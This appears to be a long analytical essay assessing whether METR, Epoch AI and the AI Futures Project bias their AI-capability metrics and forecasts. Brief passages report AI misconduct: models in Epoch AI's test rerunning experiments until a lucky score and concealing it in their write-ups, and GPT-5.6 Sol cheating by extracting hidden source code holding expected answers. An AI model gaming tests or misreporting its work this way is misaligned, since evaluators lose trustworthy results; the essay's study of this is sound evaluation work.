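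Epoch AI got a deflating result when it tested whether AI can automate AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training AI models, giving each 3,000 hours on specialised chips. They compared the results with a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published the technique, and neither model had seen it.

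On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye accounted for that. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and neither was candid about this in its write-up. Owen and Bye judged that AI is far from automating AI research, though they also called recent progress exceptionally fast.

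Epoch AI could have chosen a test that made the models look better. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models compete to train a small language model in fewer steps, and Fable 5 was among those that did far better than the rest. This result is compatible with Epoch AI's because Prime Intellect rewarded any improvement to a known measure, and none of its runs produced the kind of fundamentally new method that Epoch AI was looking for.

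*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by the team behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reaches much the same conclusion as Epoch AI, even though the team has quite different expectations and thinks AI will change society gradually. According to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the researchers behind the tests recorded their predictions before running them. The newsletter team's agreement with Epoch AI is stronger evidence than METR's would be, because METR and Epoch AI share some funders.

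Epoch AI has published evidence that models can score high on its own Epoch Capabilities Index and still fall short at real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's everyday tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and the best two scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on the index.

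### Criticism from inside

About six weeks after METR published its graph, Epoch AI researcher Ho (2025) explained in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why readers should not take the graph too literally. Ho asked why people still write their own emails, most of which take much less than an hour, if AI can do hour-long tasks.

Part of Ho's answer was that METR had measured mostly software. Had someone measured time horizons on chess, AI would have seemed capable of work lasting hours or days in the early 1990s. Ho also objected to the 50% success rate, because much real work needs to succeed 95% of the time or more. On METR's curve with β = 1, the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p is

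t = h × (1 − p) / p.

For a one-hour horizon and a required success rate of 99%, the result is 60 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds. Ho warned that METR had too little data for such estimates to be reliable. An email also often depends on conversations and preferences that the AI has no access to, while METR's tasks need little outside knowledge.

Ho's criticism was serious, but most of it was about the length of the horizon. Ho accepted that METR had found exponential improvement on software-like tasks, and thought the seven-month doubling time mattered more than the horizon itself. Thomas Kwa, replying beneath the essay, broadly agreed about the differences between fields and added that the rate of improvement also varied significantly. But when another reader suggested that tests closer to real economic value would show slower progress, Kwa predicted that these tests would be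 harder by a constant factor and that AI performance on them would improve at similar rates. If Kwa is right, Ho's objections lower the line on METR's graph but do not reduce its slope.

Nine months after the paper appeared, Kwa wrote a list of the metric's limitations, and METR put an edited version on its own site. Some items correct misreadings, such as the idea that people can safely hand a model every task shorter than its time horizon. In others, Kwa admitted that he did not know why the price of a job failed to predict whether AI could do it in a set of freelance jobs that OpenAI had studied. He also conceded that METR's curve has too few adjustable numbers to fit the 80% horizon separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. He thought it was hard to build a test of tasks a computer can mark that did not overestimate real-world performance,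 because AI companies train models on such tasks.

METR had estimated the length of most of its longer tasks without timing anyone, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025. Kwa still stood by the long-run doubling time of six or seven months, which such an error would barely change. But the faster recent trend has since become the headline result, and it depends on the long tasks that Kwa was least sure about.

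The list is impressive as disclosure. It contains objections that a hostile critic would have wanted to raise, and METR published them itself. But the list came much later than the graph, after the seven-month figure had spread around the world without the objections.

### How much unwelcome results prove

A result that goes against a group's interests is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a biased group would have been less likely to publish it. That depends on how much publishing it would hurt the group. The coding trial is weaker evidence than it first appears, because publishing it seems to have done METR very little harm. METR's home page lists 23 items of press coverage, and ten of them date from 10 to 21 July 2025, just when the trial came out. Most of those ten are probably about the trial, whose result surprised even its authors, according to Fortune. METR now presents the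 trial to donors as an achievement, and it raised its $71 million a year after the trial came out.

The trial may have made the time horizon more persuasive. Readers who see METR publish unfavourable results about AI tools will be more inclined to believe its findings about AI agents. A calculating organisation could exploit this by being scrupulous about side questions while protecting its headline figure. Nothing METR has published suggests that it thinks this way, and the communication post suggests the opposite. But publishing the trial doesn't distinguish an honest group from a calculating one, because both would have done it.

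In August 2026, METR announced two security incidents. It said attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Disclosing this seems riskier for METR than publishing the trial, because AI companies trust it with secrets and the admission could have hurt it. METR also had little prestige to gain. In that respect the disclosure is a better sign of candour than the trial, but it has nothing to do with how METR measures AI.

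It is harder to say which results would be unwelcome to Epoch AI. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, expects full automation around 2045, so a finding that AI is far from automating research suits his forecast. The same finding is awkward for a client such as OpenAI and perhaps for a donor worried about rapid progress. Whether it goes against Epoch AI's interest depends on which interest is meant, and anyone can choose the interest that supports their argument after seeing the result.

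Examples picked from the same few issues of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, could also make Epoch AI look either alarmist or sceptical. In early October, Stewart (2026) announced that nearly two billion AI agents, at the upper bound, could soon exist, and that the price of AI was falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that AI could not yet do Epoch AI's jobs, but had gone in six months from struggling with a difficult video game to winning over 90% of the time at its basic level. In July, Epoch AI had reported both that AI models struggled to learn from a board game and that there were signs AI was finding software flaws on a large scale.

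Most importantly, the trial did not test METR's main metric, the time horizon. The trial measured experienced people using AI on code they knew well, while the time horizon measures AI working alone on self-contained tasks. One result could therefore be correct whether or not the other is. The finding about maintainers comes closer to testing the metric because it compares rates of improvement, but it covers only five models on one benchmark.

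### What a full count would add

A reader who knows of five unwelcome results from one group can't tell from the public record whether the group produced five and published them all, or produced ten and withheld half. A full count would list every study the group started, what it found, and whether and when the group published it.

Now suppose the reader learns that there were only five. A group that buried each unwelcome result with a probability of one half would publish all five only

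(1/2)^5 = 1/32

of the time, or about 3%. If it had produced ten and published all ten, the figure would be 1 in 1,024. The same unwelcome results become far stronger evidence once the reader knows that none are missing.

The count would have to include welcome results as well. A group that publishes 60% of its unwelcome results is probably biased if it publishes 90% of its welcome ones, but it may just be short of staff if it publishes 60% of both. METR gives short staffing as its reason for not testing every model. Delays matter too, since a group could publish everything but hold back unwelcome results until nobody cared. Someone would also have to decide which results were unwelcome before seeing them, for instance by recording what the staff expected. Otherwise the labels would be as flexible as they are for Epoch AI now.

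METR's public list of updates cannot serve this purpose because it contains only what METR published. METR does at least feature its best-known unwelcome result, the coding trial, beside the time horizon paper on its home page.

Even a complete count would not reveal bias inside a published study. A group could publish every result it obtained and still get a steep trend by choosing favourable tasks or years. Checking for that means examining the choices one at a time to see whether each makes the trend steeper or flatter.

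## Whether design choices lean toward steeper or higher trends

Both sides agree that METR had to make many choices when it built the time horizon, but they disagree about whether those choices form a pattern. If METR's interests shaped the metric, most of its choices should lean in the direction that serves those interests, whereas an impartial group's choices should lean both ways.

A design choice can make the trend higher, so that every model appears able to do longer tasks, or steeper, so that the doubling time appears shorter. Most criticism of METR's graph is about its height, but most forecasts depend on its slope.

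### Witkin's critique

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, makes the fullest case that METR's choices inflate its results. Witkin thinks the graph has too many flaws for anyone to draw meaningful conclusions from it.

Witkin begins with the tasks, which Kwa and colleagues had already acknowledged are easier than real work in five ways. A computer marks them, no other agents are involved, resources rarely run short, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and little changes unless the model acts. Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and published a chart in which no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this chart should have been METR's headline result because those tasks are closest to real work. Witkin comes closest to alleging a motive when adding that the benchmark would then have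 had much less impact.

The next objection is that models may have seen the answers in their training data, and a model that remembers a solution has not shown that it could work the problem out. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. METR used 46 groups of similar tasks, and of the 35 that Witkin traced, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions.

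Witkin mainly criticizes the human baselines. METR recruited people mostly through its employees' professional networks and got 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so in Witkin's view most of them could earn more by working slowly. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin also notes that the maintainers of METR's code worked 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. If a contractor needs five hours for a job that a specialist finishes in one, METR's graph counts it as five hours of work, even though a model that does the job replaces only one hour of the specialist's time.

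Hourly pay gives engineers less reason to work slowly than it seems to. Take an engineer earning $75 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average. The bonus for being the fastest was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time, or $300. Working an hour longer earns $75, so it pays only if it lowers the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. If another task is waiting, the engineer could earn the same $75 by starting that one, with a chance at new bonuses. Kwa and colleagues had a different concern, that the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or to give up on a hard task and move on to one where they expected to earn more.

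*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that better timing would not solve the problem. METR gave models and people tasks that need little background knowledge, which removes an advantage people have in their jobs. Forecasts of when AI will automate programming jobs should compare AI with programmers who know the code, on tasks where that knowledge matters. The critique still calls METR's work an excellent pilot.

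### METR's answers

METR did not comment for Witkin's article, but its paper and later posts deal with most of the objections.

On realism, METR concedes the height and defends the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points, after allowing for the length of the task. Their tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the penalty stayed the same at higher scores, success on a task scoring 9 would be

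(9 − 3.2) × 8.1 ≈ 47 percentage points

lower than on METR's average task. METR's choice of tasks therefore makes its horizons much longer than they would be for messy work.

The slope looks much the same in both halves. On tasks that take people less than an hour, AI's success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is good evidence against the idea that AI is improving only at tidy tasks. But the messier half was not very messy, so it can't be used to tell how fast AI is improving at work with a messiness score of 12.

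METR also had a decent reason not to lead with the chart Witkin prefers. Tasks in the messier half tended to be longer, so their length partly explains the low scores. The researchers had chosen messiness factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time, which could exaggerate how much messiness lowers scores.

In March 2026, METR recalculated its horizons using only private tasks to check for leaked answers. Its task collection had grown by then, and 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks had public solutions. Most models' horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, nearly all because the new calculation left out its successes on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised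 them. Leaked answers therefore probably don't explain the trend, although the model with the longest horizon at the time was also the one whose horizon depended most on public tasks.

METR has so few baselines partly because they take so much work. A commenter replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the incomplete set took several researcher-years, and expects the difficulty of adding tasks to grow exponentially with their length. Witkin was right that METR's error bars ignore uncertainty in the human times, and expected that uncertainty to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler later included it, the error bars on the horizons widened by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

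A reader replied to Witkin that METR had found similar exponential growth in other fields. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, though horizons for visual computer use were not. Witkin answered beneath the Transformer article that the other benchmarks share METR's flaws: annotators guessed many of the task lengths, the tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train their models for all of them. Agreement between the benchmarks is therefore weak confirmation of METR's trend. Witkin thinks the graph should not change anyone's mind, except perhaps that of someone who doubted that AI was improving at software.

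Witkin is right about the shared flaws but goes too far in treating the graph as worthless. METR's horizons rose about 3,300-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and o3. Even if the full 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers inflated o3's horizon but not GPT-2's, the horizon would still have risen more than 180-fold.

### How inflated baselines affect the slope

Suppose METR's human times are all ten times too long. Every model's horizon is then ten times too long as well, but the ratio between any two models is unaffected, so the doubling time stays at seven months. AI reaches any given horizon later than METR predicts, by

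log₂(10) × 7 ≈ 23 months.

The slope changes if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose true length grows only as the 0.8 power of measured length. Whenever the measured horizon doubles, the true horizon grows by a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, and the true doubling time is

7 / 0.8 = 8.75 months.

Going from a true horizon of one hour to a true horizon of one working month would then take about 13 months longer. The distortion would have to be large. METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, and the true ratio would have to be only about 1,600, a sixfold overstatement. Kwa relied on the 10,000-fold range when he argued in METR's list of limitations that even an error that depends on task length would not change the doubling time much.

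Witkin suspects an error of this kind, because specialists might do METR's "long" tasks far faster than its contractors did, while nobody can do a one-minute task much faster. Better baselines would then flatten the trend. METR's limited evidence mostly suggests the opposite. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on six problems from SWE-bench Verified, for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Four of the problems were estimated to take about four minutes and took the contractors an average of 33 minutes, more than eight times as long. The other two were estimated to take about two hours and took them only 10% longer.

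If unfamiliarity mostly lengthens short tasks, contractors' times make the trend look too flat. METR's result for SWE-bench Verified fits this explanation. When the researchers used annotators' estimates as the task lengths, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. METR trusted its contractors' times and treated the 70 days as an artefact. Someone who agrees with Witkin that METR should time people who know the code has a reason to prefer the estimates that gave 70 days. Six problems are far too few to settle the question, but a group seeking the steepest defensible trend would have emphasized the 70-day result more.

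One feature of the original trend does support Witkin. METR's employees did the shortest tasks, with a tool that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, so any inflation in the contractors' times affects recent models but not GPT-2. If the contractors' times were ten times too long and the employees' times were right, the horizon would have grown 330-fold between GPT-2 and o3, which is 8.4 doublings instead of 11.7. Judging by those two models alone, the doubling time would rise from 207 days to

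207 × 11.7 / 8.4 ≈ 288 days.

A factor of ten is probably too high, because most of METR's tasks require less background knowledge than repairing its own code does. The problem also disappears if the trend leaves out the very short tasks. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 and got a doubling time of 172 days. Inflated baselines therefore cast more doubt on METR's six-year trend than on its claim of fast recent progress.

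### Thin data and the choice of curve

The recent trend has a different weakness, a shortage of long tasks. The 14 original tasks that mattered most for the best models of 2025 took between one and four hours, and only six took more than two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six, which lowered its horizon to 59 minutes even though it succeeded at about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours.

In January 2026, METR expanded the collection to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

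Because there are so few long tasks, the newest models' horizons depend heavily on how METR analyses the results. METR examined this in its March 2026 analysis, after correcting the curve-fitting mistake. The mistake had tended to make the trend steeper, because it lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

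METR then tried about ten other ways of turning success rates into a horizon. Some gave every model's curve the same steepness, some allowed for occasional failures at trivial tasks, and some assumed no particular shape for the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Both changes have the same cause. Models sometimes fail at tasks that should be very easy, and METR's standard curve treats such failures as almost impossible, so a few of them force it to slope more gently. A gentler curve crosses the 50% line further to the right and the 80% line further to the left. METR illustrated the problem by pretending that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This imaginary model is better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon is nine hours instead of 12. (Its 80% horizon nearly doubles,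 to more than two hours.)

METR's standard curve therefore makes recent models look better on the number METR reports first and worse on the one it reports second. METR chose the curve in 2025, when the effect was small, and published the comparison itself, so the choice is less suspicious than it looks. The same-steepness version best predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation, so there is a good case for switching to it.

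Errors in the human times also matter more for the newest models. METR estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks that look longest tend to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% and hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. METR stressed that this correction was very uncertain.

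These problems mostly inflate the last few points. If the newest model's horizon should be 35% shorter and that of a model from two years earlier is correct, METR has counted log₂(1/0.65) ≈ 0.6 doublings too many. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, two years contain about 6.7 doublings, so the corrected doubling time is

24 / (6.7 − 0.6) ≈ 4 months.

The recent trend would be slightly slower, but still much faster than one doubling every seven months. METR adds that the results of nearly all its alternative analyses stay within its published error bars, and that the particular set of tasks it has creates more uncertainty than how it analyses them.

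Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch between two and 30 minutes of human time, which a model can move through quickly with a small improvement. This is another reason to doubt part of the acceleration. On METR's figures, the best models went from about nine minutes to 29 between late 2023 and late 2024, entirely within that range. Some of the speed-up in 2024 may therefore have come from using human time to measure difficulty. The easy stretch can't explain growth after models passed 30 minutes.

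### Counting the choices

The table sets out ten of METR's choices, with the effect of each compared to the most obvious alternative.

| METR's choice | Effect on the level | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Use tidy tasks that a computer can mark | Higher | No clear effect in METR's test |
| Time contractors, not maintainers | Higher, by 5 to 18 times on METR's own code | Disputed |
| Pay by the hour, with bonuses | Probably higher | Unknown |
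| Leave out failed human attempts | Lower | Small |
| Use the geometric mean of human times | Lower | Small |
| Require 50% success, not 80% | Higher, by 4 to 6 times | Almost none |
| Fit a separate steepness for each model | Higher for recent models | Steeper recently |
| Keep public tasks | Higher for Opus 4.6, mixed for others | Slightly steeper recently |
| Treat uncertain task lengths as exact | Higher for the newest models | Steeper recently |
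| Mark runs pass or fail, without partial credit | Lower | Flatter |

Two of the choices that lower the horizon have received little attention. According to Kwa's list for METR, using ordinary means would make the average human times about 25% longer. Kwa and colleagues also found that giving partial credit would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about one hour to nearly two and make the trend steeper. They decided against partial credit because they thought it overstated what recent models could do.

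A sign test is a simple way to ask whether such a list is lopsided. If each choice were equally likely to lean up or down, like a coin toss, the chance that nine or more out of ten would lean up is

(10 + 1) / 2^10 = 11/1,024,

or about 1%. Nine upward choices would therefore be hard to put down to luck. In the table, seven choices raise the level and three lower it. Chance alone would produce seven or more upward choices about 17% of the time, so the table is weak evidence of a lean. For the slope, only four choices have a clear direction. Three make the trend steeper and one makes it flatter, which chance would match or exceed 31% of the time.

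Even a more lopsided count would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because the choices are not independent. The three that steepen the recent trend all do so because of the same few models and the same shortage of long tasks. If ten choices came from three independent decisions, each equally likely to lean up or down, all ten would lean up by chance one time in eight.

Critics also decide which choices to count. If a group makes 30 choices, of which 15 push the trend up and 15 push it down, a critic could accurately list ten that push it up and a defender could list ten that push it down. Witkin's article concentrates on choices that raise the horizon and does not mention that METR left out failed attempts, which shortened the horizon. A fair count would require someone to list the choices before knowing their effects.

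A third problem is that design choices can lean upward for innocent reasons. Tidy tasks, automatic marking and contractors are cheaper or easier to arrange than the alternatives, and they all raise the level of the trend. A small group with no opinion about AI would probably have made the same choices.

METR's later choices are mixed too. The open-ended tasks in the November 2026 update make models look worse. Kinniment and colleagues also included a section of robustness checks and an appendix on how they estimate difficulty. Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who expects AI to change society gradually, told MIT Technology Review he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

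### An experiment on researchers' beliefs

To test whether researchers' beliefs affect their design choices, one could give many researchers the same data and question, record their beliefs beforehand, and compare their choices. Counting how many of one group's choices lean toward steeper or higher trends is a weaker test, because it can't show what those researchers would have chosen with different beliefs.

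Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed an experiment with 158 researchers in 71 teams. The researchers first said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Every team then used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models in total, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

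Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. Among the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant and 3.7% were positive and significant. For the pro-immigration teams, the figures were 2.8% and 5.9%. The two groups' average results were close, but the gap widened once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for differences such as the researchers' academic disciplines. The adjusted gap was as large as the gap between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the results.

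About two thirds of that gap came from five choices:

- whether to combine attitudes to different welfare programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a share of the population or as a yearly flow
- whether to use a method that accounts for variation between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the survey from 2016.

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of methods that produced the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that produced the most positive ones. Other participants graded each team's methods without knowing which team had used them or what it had found, and they gave the moderate teams the highest average marks.

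No single choice made much difference in this experiment. The results depended on how the choices combined, which a sign test would miss because it counts each choice separately. METR's choices could likewise look balanced one at a time and still add up to a steeper trend, or mostly lean one way and still largely cancel out.

The finding is disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that it depends on a coding error that in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams. When they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The effect also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weighting from an earlier paper that Breznau co-wrote on the same experiment. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, also dismisses the study.

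Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no coding error and that their conclusions needed no correction. Their original paper tried 883 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect of ideology in 88% of them, by a fairly lenient standard. But it also admitted that the experiment was not designed to test for ideological bias, that it included very few anti-immigration teams (nine), and that the size of the effect was uncertain. The two sides now disagree about discretionary choices in the analysis, the same kind of choices the study examined. The study's design is a good model for testing AI metrics, but its result is too fragile to serve as evidence that METR's beliefs must have affected its work.

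The experiment also could not show that beliefs caused the choices, because nobody can randomly assign opinions to researchers. Researchers can, however, randomly assign opinions to AI agents. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), the pro-immigration instructions describe the agent as a scientist who wants much looser immigration laws, and also require it to analyse the data rigorously. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) tested similar personas on the immigration data. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and nine of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. But with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. Agents may follow a persona because they think the user wants them to, so even the results that matched the personas are only a rough guide to how people's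 beliefs affect their work.

Nothing comparable seems to exist for AI metrics. METR, ErnestScribbler, and Nguyen and Fithian all tested whether other choices would change the results, but none of them compared analysts who expected different answers. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so it would be fairly easy to have teams that expect fast progress and teams that expect slow progress each estimate the doubling time from the same data.

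Such an experiment would still leave out the choice of tasks, which METR considers the biggest source of uncertainty. The teams Borjas and Breznau studied all received the same data, and teams working from METR's results would inherit its tasks and most of its human times. Testing whether beliefs influence which tasks a group picks would require teams with different expectations to build their own task collections, which would take each team several researcher-years.

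## Whether the groups' forecasts err in one direction

A group that exaggerates AI progress should, on average, forecast more progress than occurs. Checking this requires only an old forecast and a later measurement, which is much less work than having rival teams build their own tasks. METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project have all published enough for a rough check. Since early 2025, AI has mostly improved faster than they expected, although the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. But METR and Epoch AI also produced most of the later measurements, which makes the check less reliable.

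### METR's seven-month doubling time

In March 2025 METR's headline was that time horizons doubled every seven months. Nine months later, in the list of limitations on METR's site, Kwa mentioned that they had since risen about sixfold. At the headline rate they would have risen by a factor of only

2^(9/7) ≈ 2.4.

A sixfold rise in nine months implies a doubling time of

9 / log₂(6) ≈ 3.5 months,

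which is half the headline figure.

METR had also reported a faster recent rate. Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days, or 4.7 months, which predicts a 3.8-fold rise. METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up to one doubling every three to five months, which predicts a 3.5-fold to 8-fold rise, though only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The forecast in METR's note was therefore about right, and its headline forecast was much too slow. A group looking for the most dramatic number it could defend would have been tempted to lead with the faster rate.

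"Sixfold" was slightly too high. METR's estimates at the time were 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. That is a 5.2-fold rise, or a doubling every 3.8 months. The second estimate was also very uncertain. If Opus 4.5's horizon was really 109 minutes, the bottom of its 95% interval, the forecast of a doubling every seven months would have been a little too fast.

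Later models made the direction of the error much clearer. Both forecasts in the table start from a one-hour horizon in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. The last measurement is the working week that Faisal reported, counted here as 40 hours.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 3.8 hours | 4.8 hours (Opus 4.5) |
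| February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 5.5 hours | about 12 hours (Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 8 hours | 22 hours | about 40 hours, on new tasks |

Opus 4.6's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end was above the seven-month line.

METR's forecast for month-long tasks will probably turn out too slow as well. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to manage these tasks around mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Going from 40-hour tasks to month-long tasks of 167 hours takes about 2.1 doublings. At METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027. If growth slowed immediately to seven months per doubling, AI would still reach them in early 2028, before the interval begins.

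METR changed its tasks in January 2026, so some of the apparent speed-up could have come from the new tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones for models since 2023. For models since 2024, the doubling times were 109 and 89 days. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it called a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

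The new tasks steepened the recent trend, but they can't account for the forecast error, because the doubling time on the old tasks is still only 109 days, or 3.6 months. METR described growth during 2025 as "consistent with historical trends" in that announcement, although its own figures would have supported a much more dramatic description.

Some people close to METR had expected longer horizons. Ryan Greenblatt, who advised on scoring for METR's paper, had thought there were reasonable arguments that the best horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 arrived that month with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he acknowledged that this very fast progress had not happened and estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for the year so far. Scoring METR's forecast that August would have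 shown a much smaller error than scoring it six months later.

### When the tasks became too easy

By February 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Its collection had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

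OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem worse in June, because it often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. The two figures are

log₂(270 / 11.3) ≈ 4.6 doublings

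apart, or more than 16 months of progress at METR's latest rate. METR published both and considered the higher one far outside the range it could measure. Its usual rule put Sol slightly below Opus 4.6, a model four months older, so METR's standard method produced no sign of progress between the two.

Because of this gap, nobody can properly score a forecast for mid-2026 on METR's metric. The results METR published in November come from longer and more open-ended tasks, and even for those tasks Kinniment and colleagues added an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon.

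Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard the period was to predict. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out weeks later, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week is near the top of the original range and well below the revised guess. So far the revision looks too large, though the year had not quite ended and the tasks had changed.

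### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November its newsletter, The Epoch Brief, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the estimated rate. Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

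GPT-5 gives a convenient starting point, because Epoch AI fixed its score at 150 and OpenAI released it in August 2025. Fifteen months at 14 points a year gives

150 + 14 × 1.25 = 167.5.

The actual score was 6.5 points higher, equal to more than five months of progress. This calculation assumes that GPT-5 was exactly on the trend, and two strong releases in one month are too few to establish a new rate. An estimate of a past trend also isn't quite a forecast. But someone who had extended Epoch AI's trend line would have underestimated progress.

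### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has made errors in both directions. Its scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with events and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months in reality.

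Critics would expect this kind of error from people who worry about AI. But the project measured the error and published it. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a more flattering 75% to 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse indicator and led with 65%.

The project's formal forecasts first moved later and then earlier. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that median to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount.

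METR's measurements caused much of that change. The forecasters adopted METR's new tasks, added its results for three new models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. On a simple exponential trend, that judgement alone shortens the forecast by log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

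In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers, and their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

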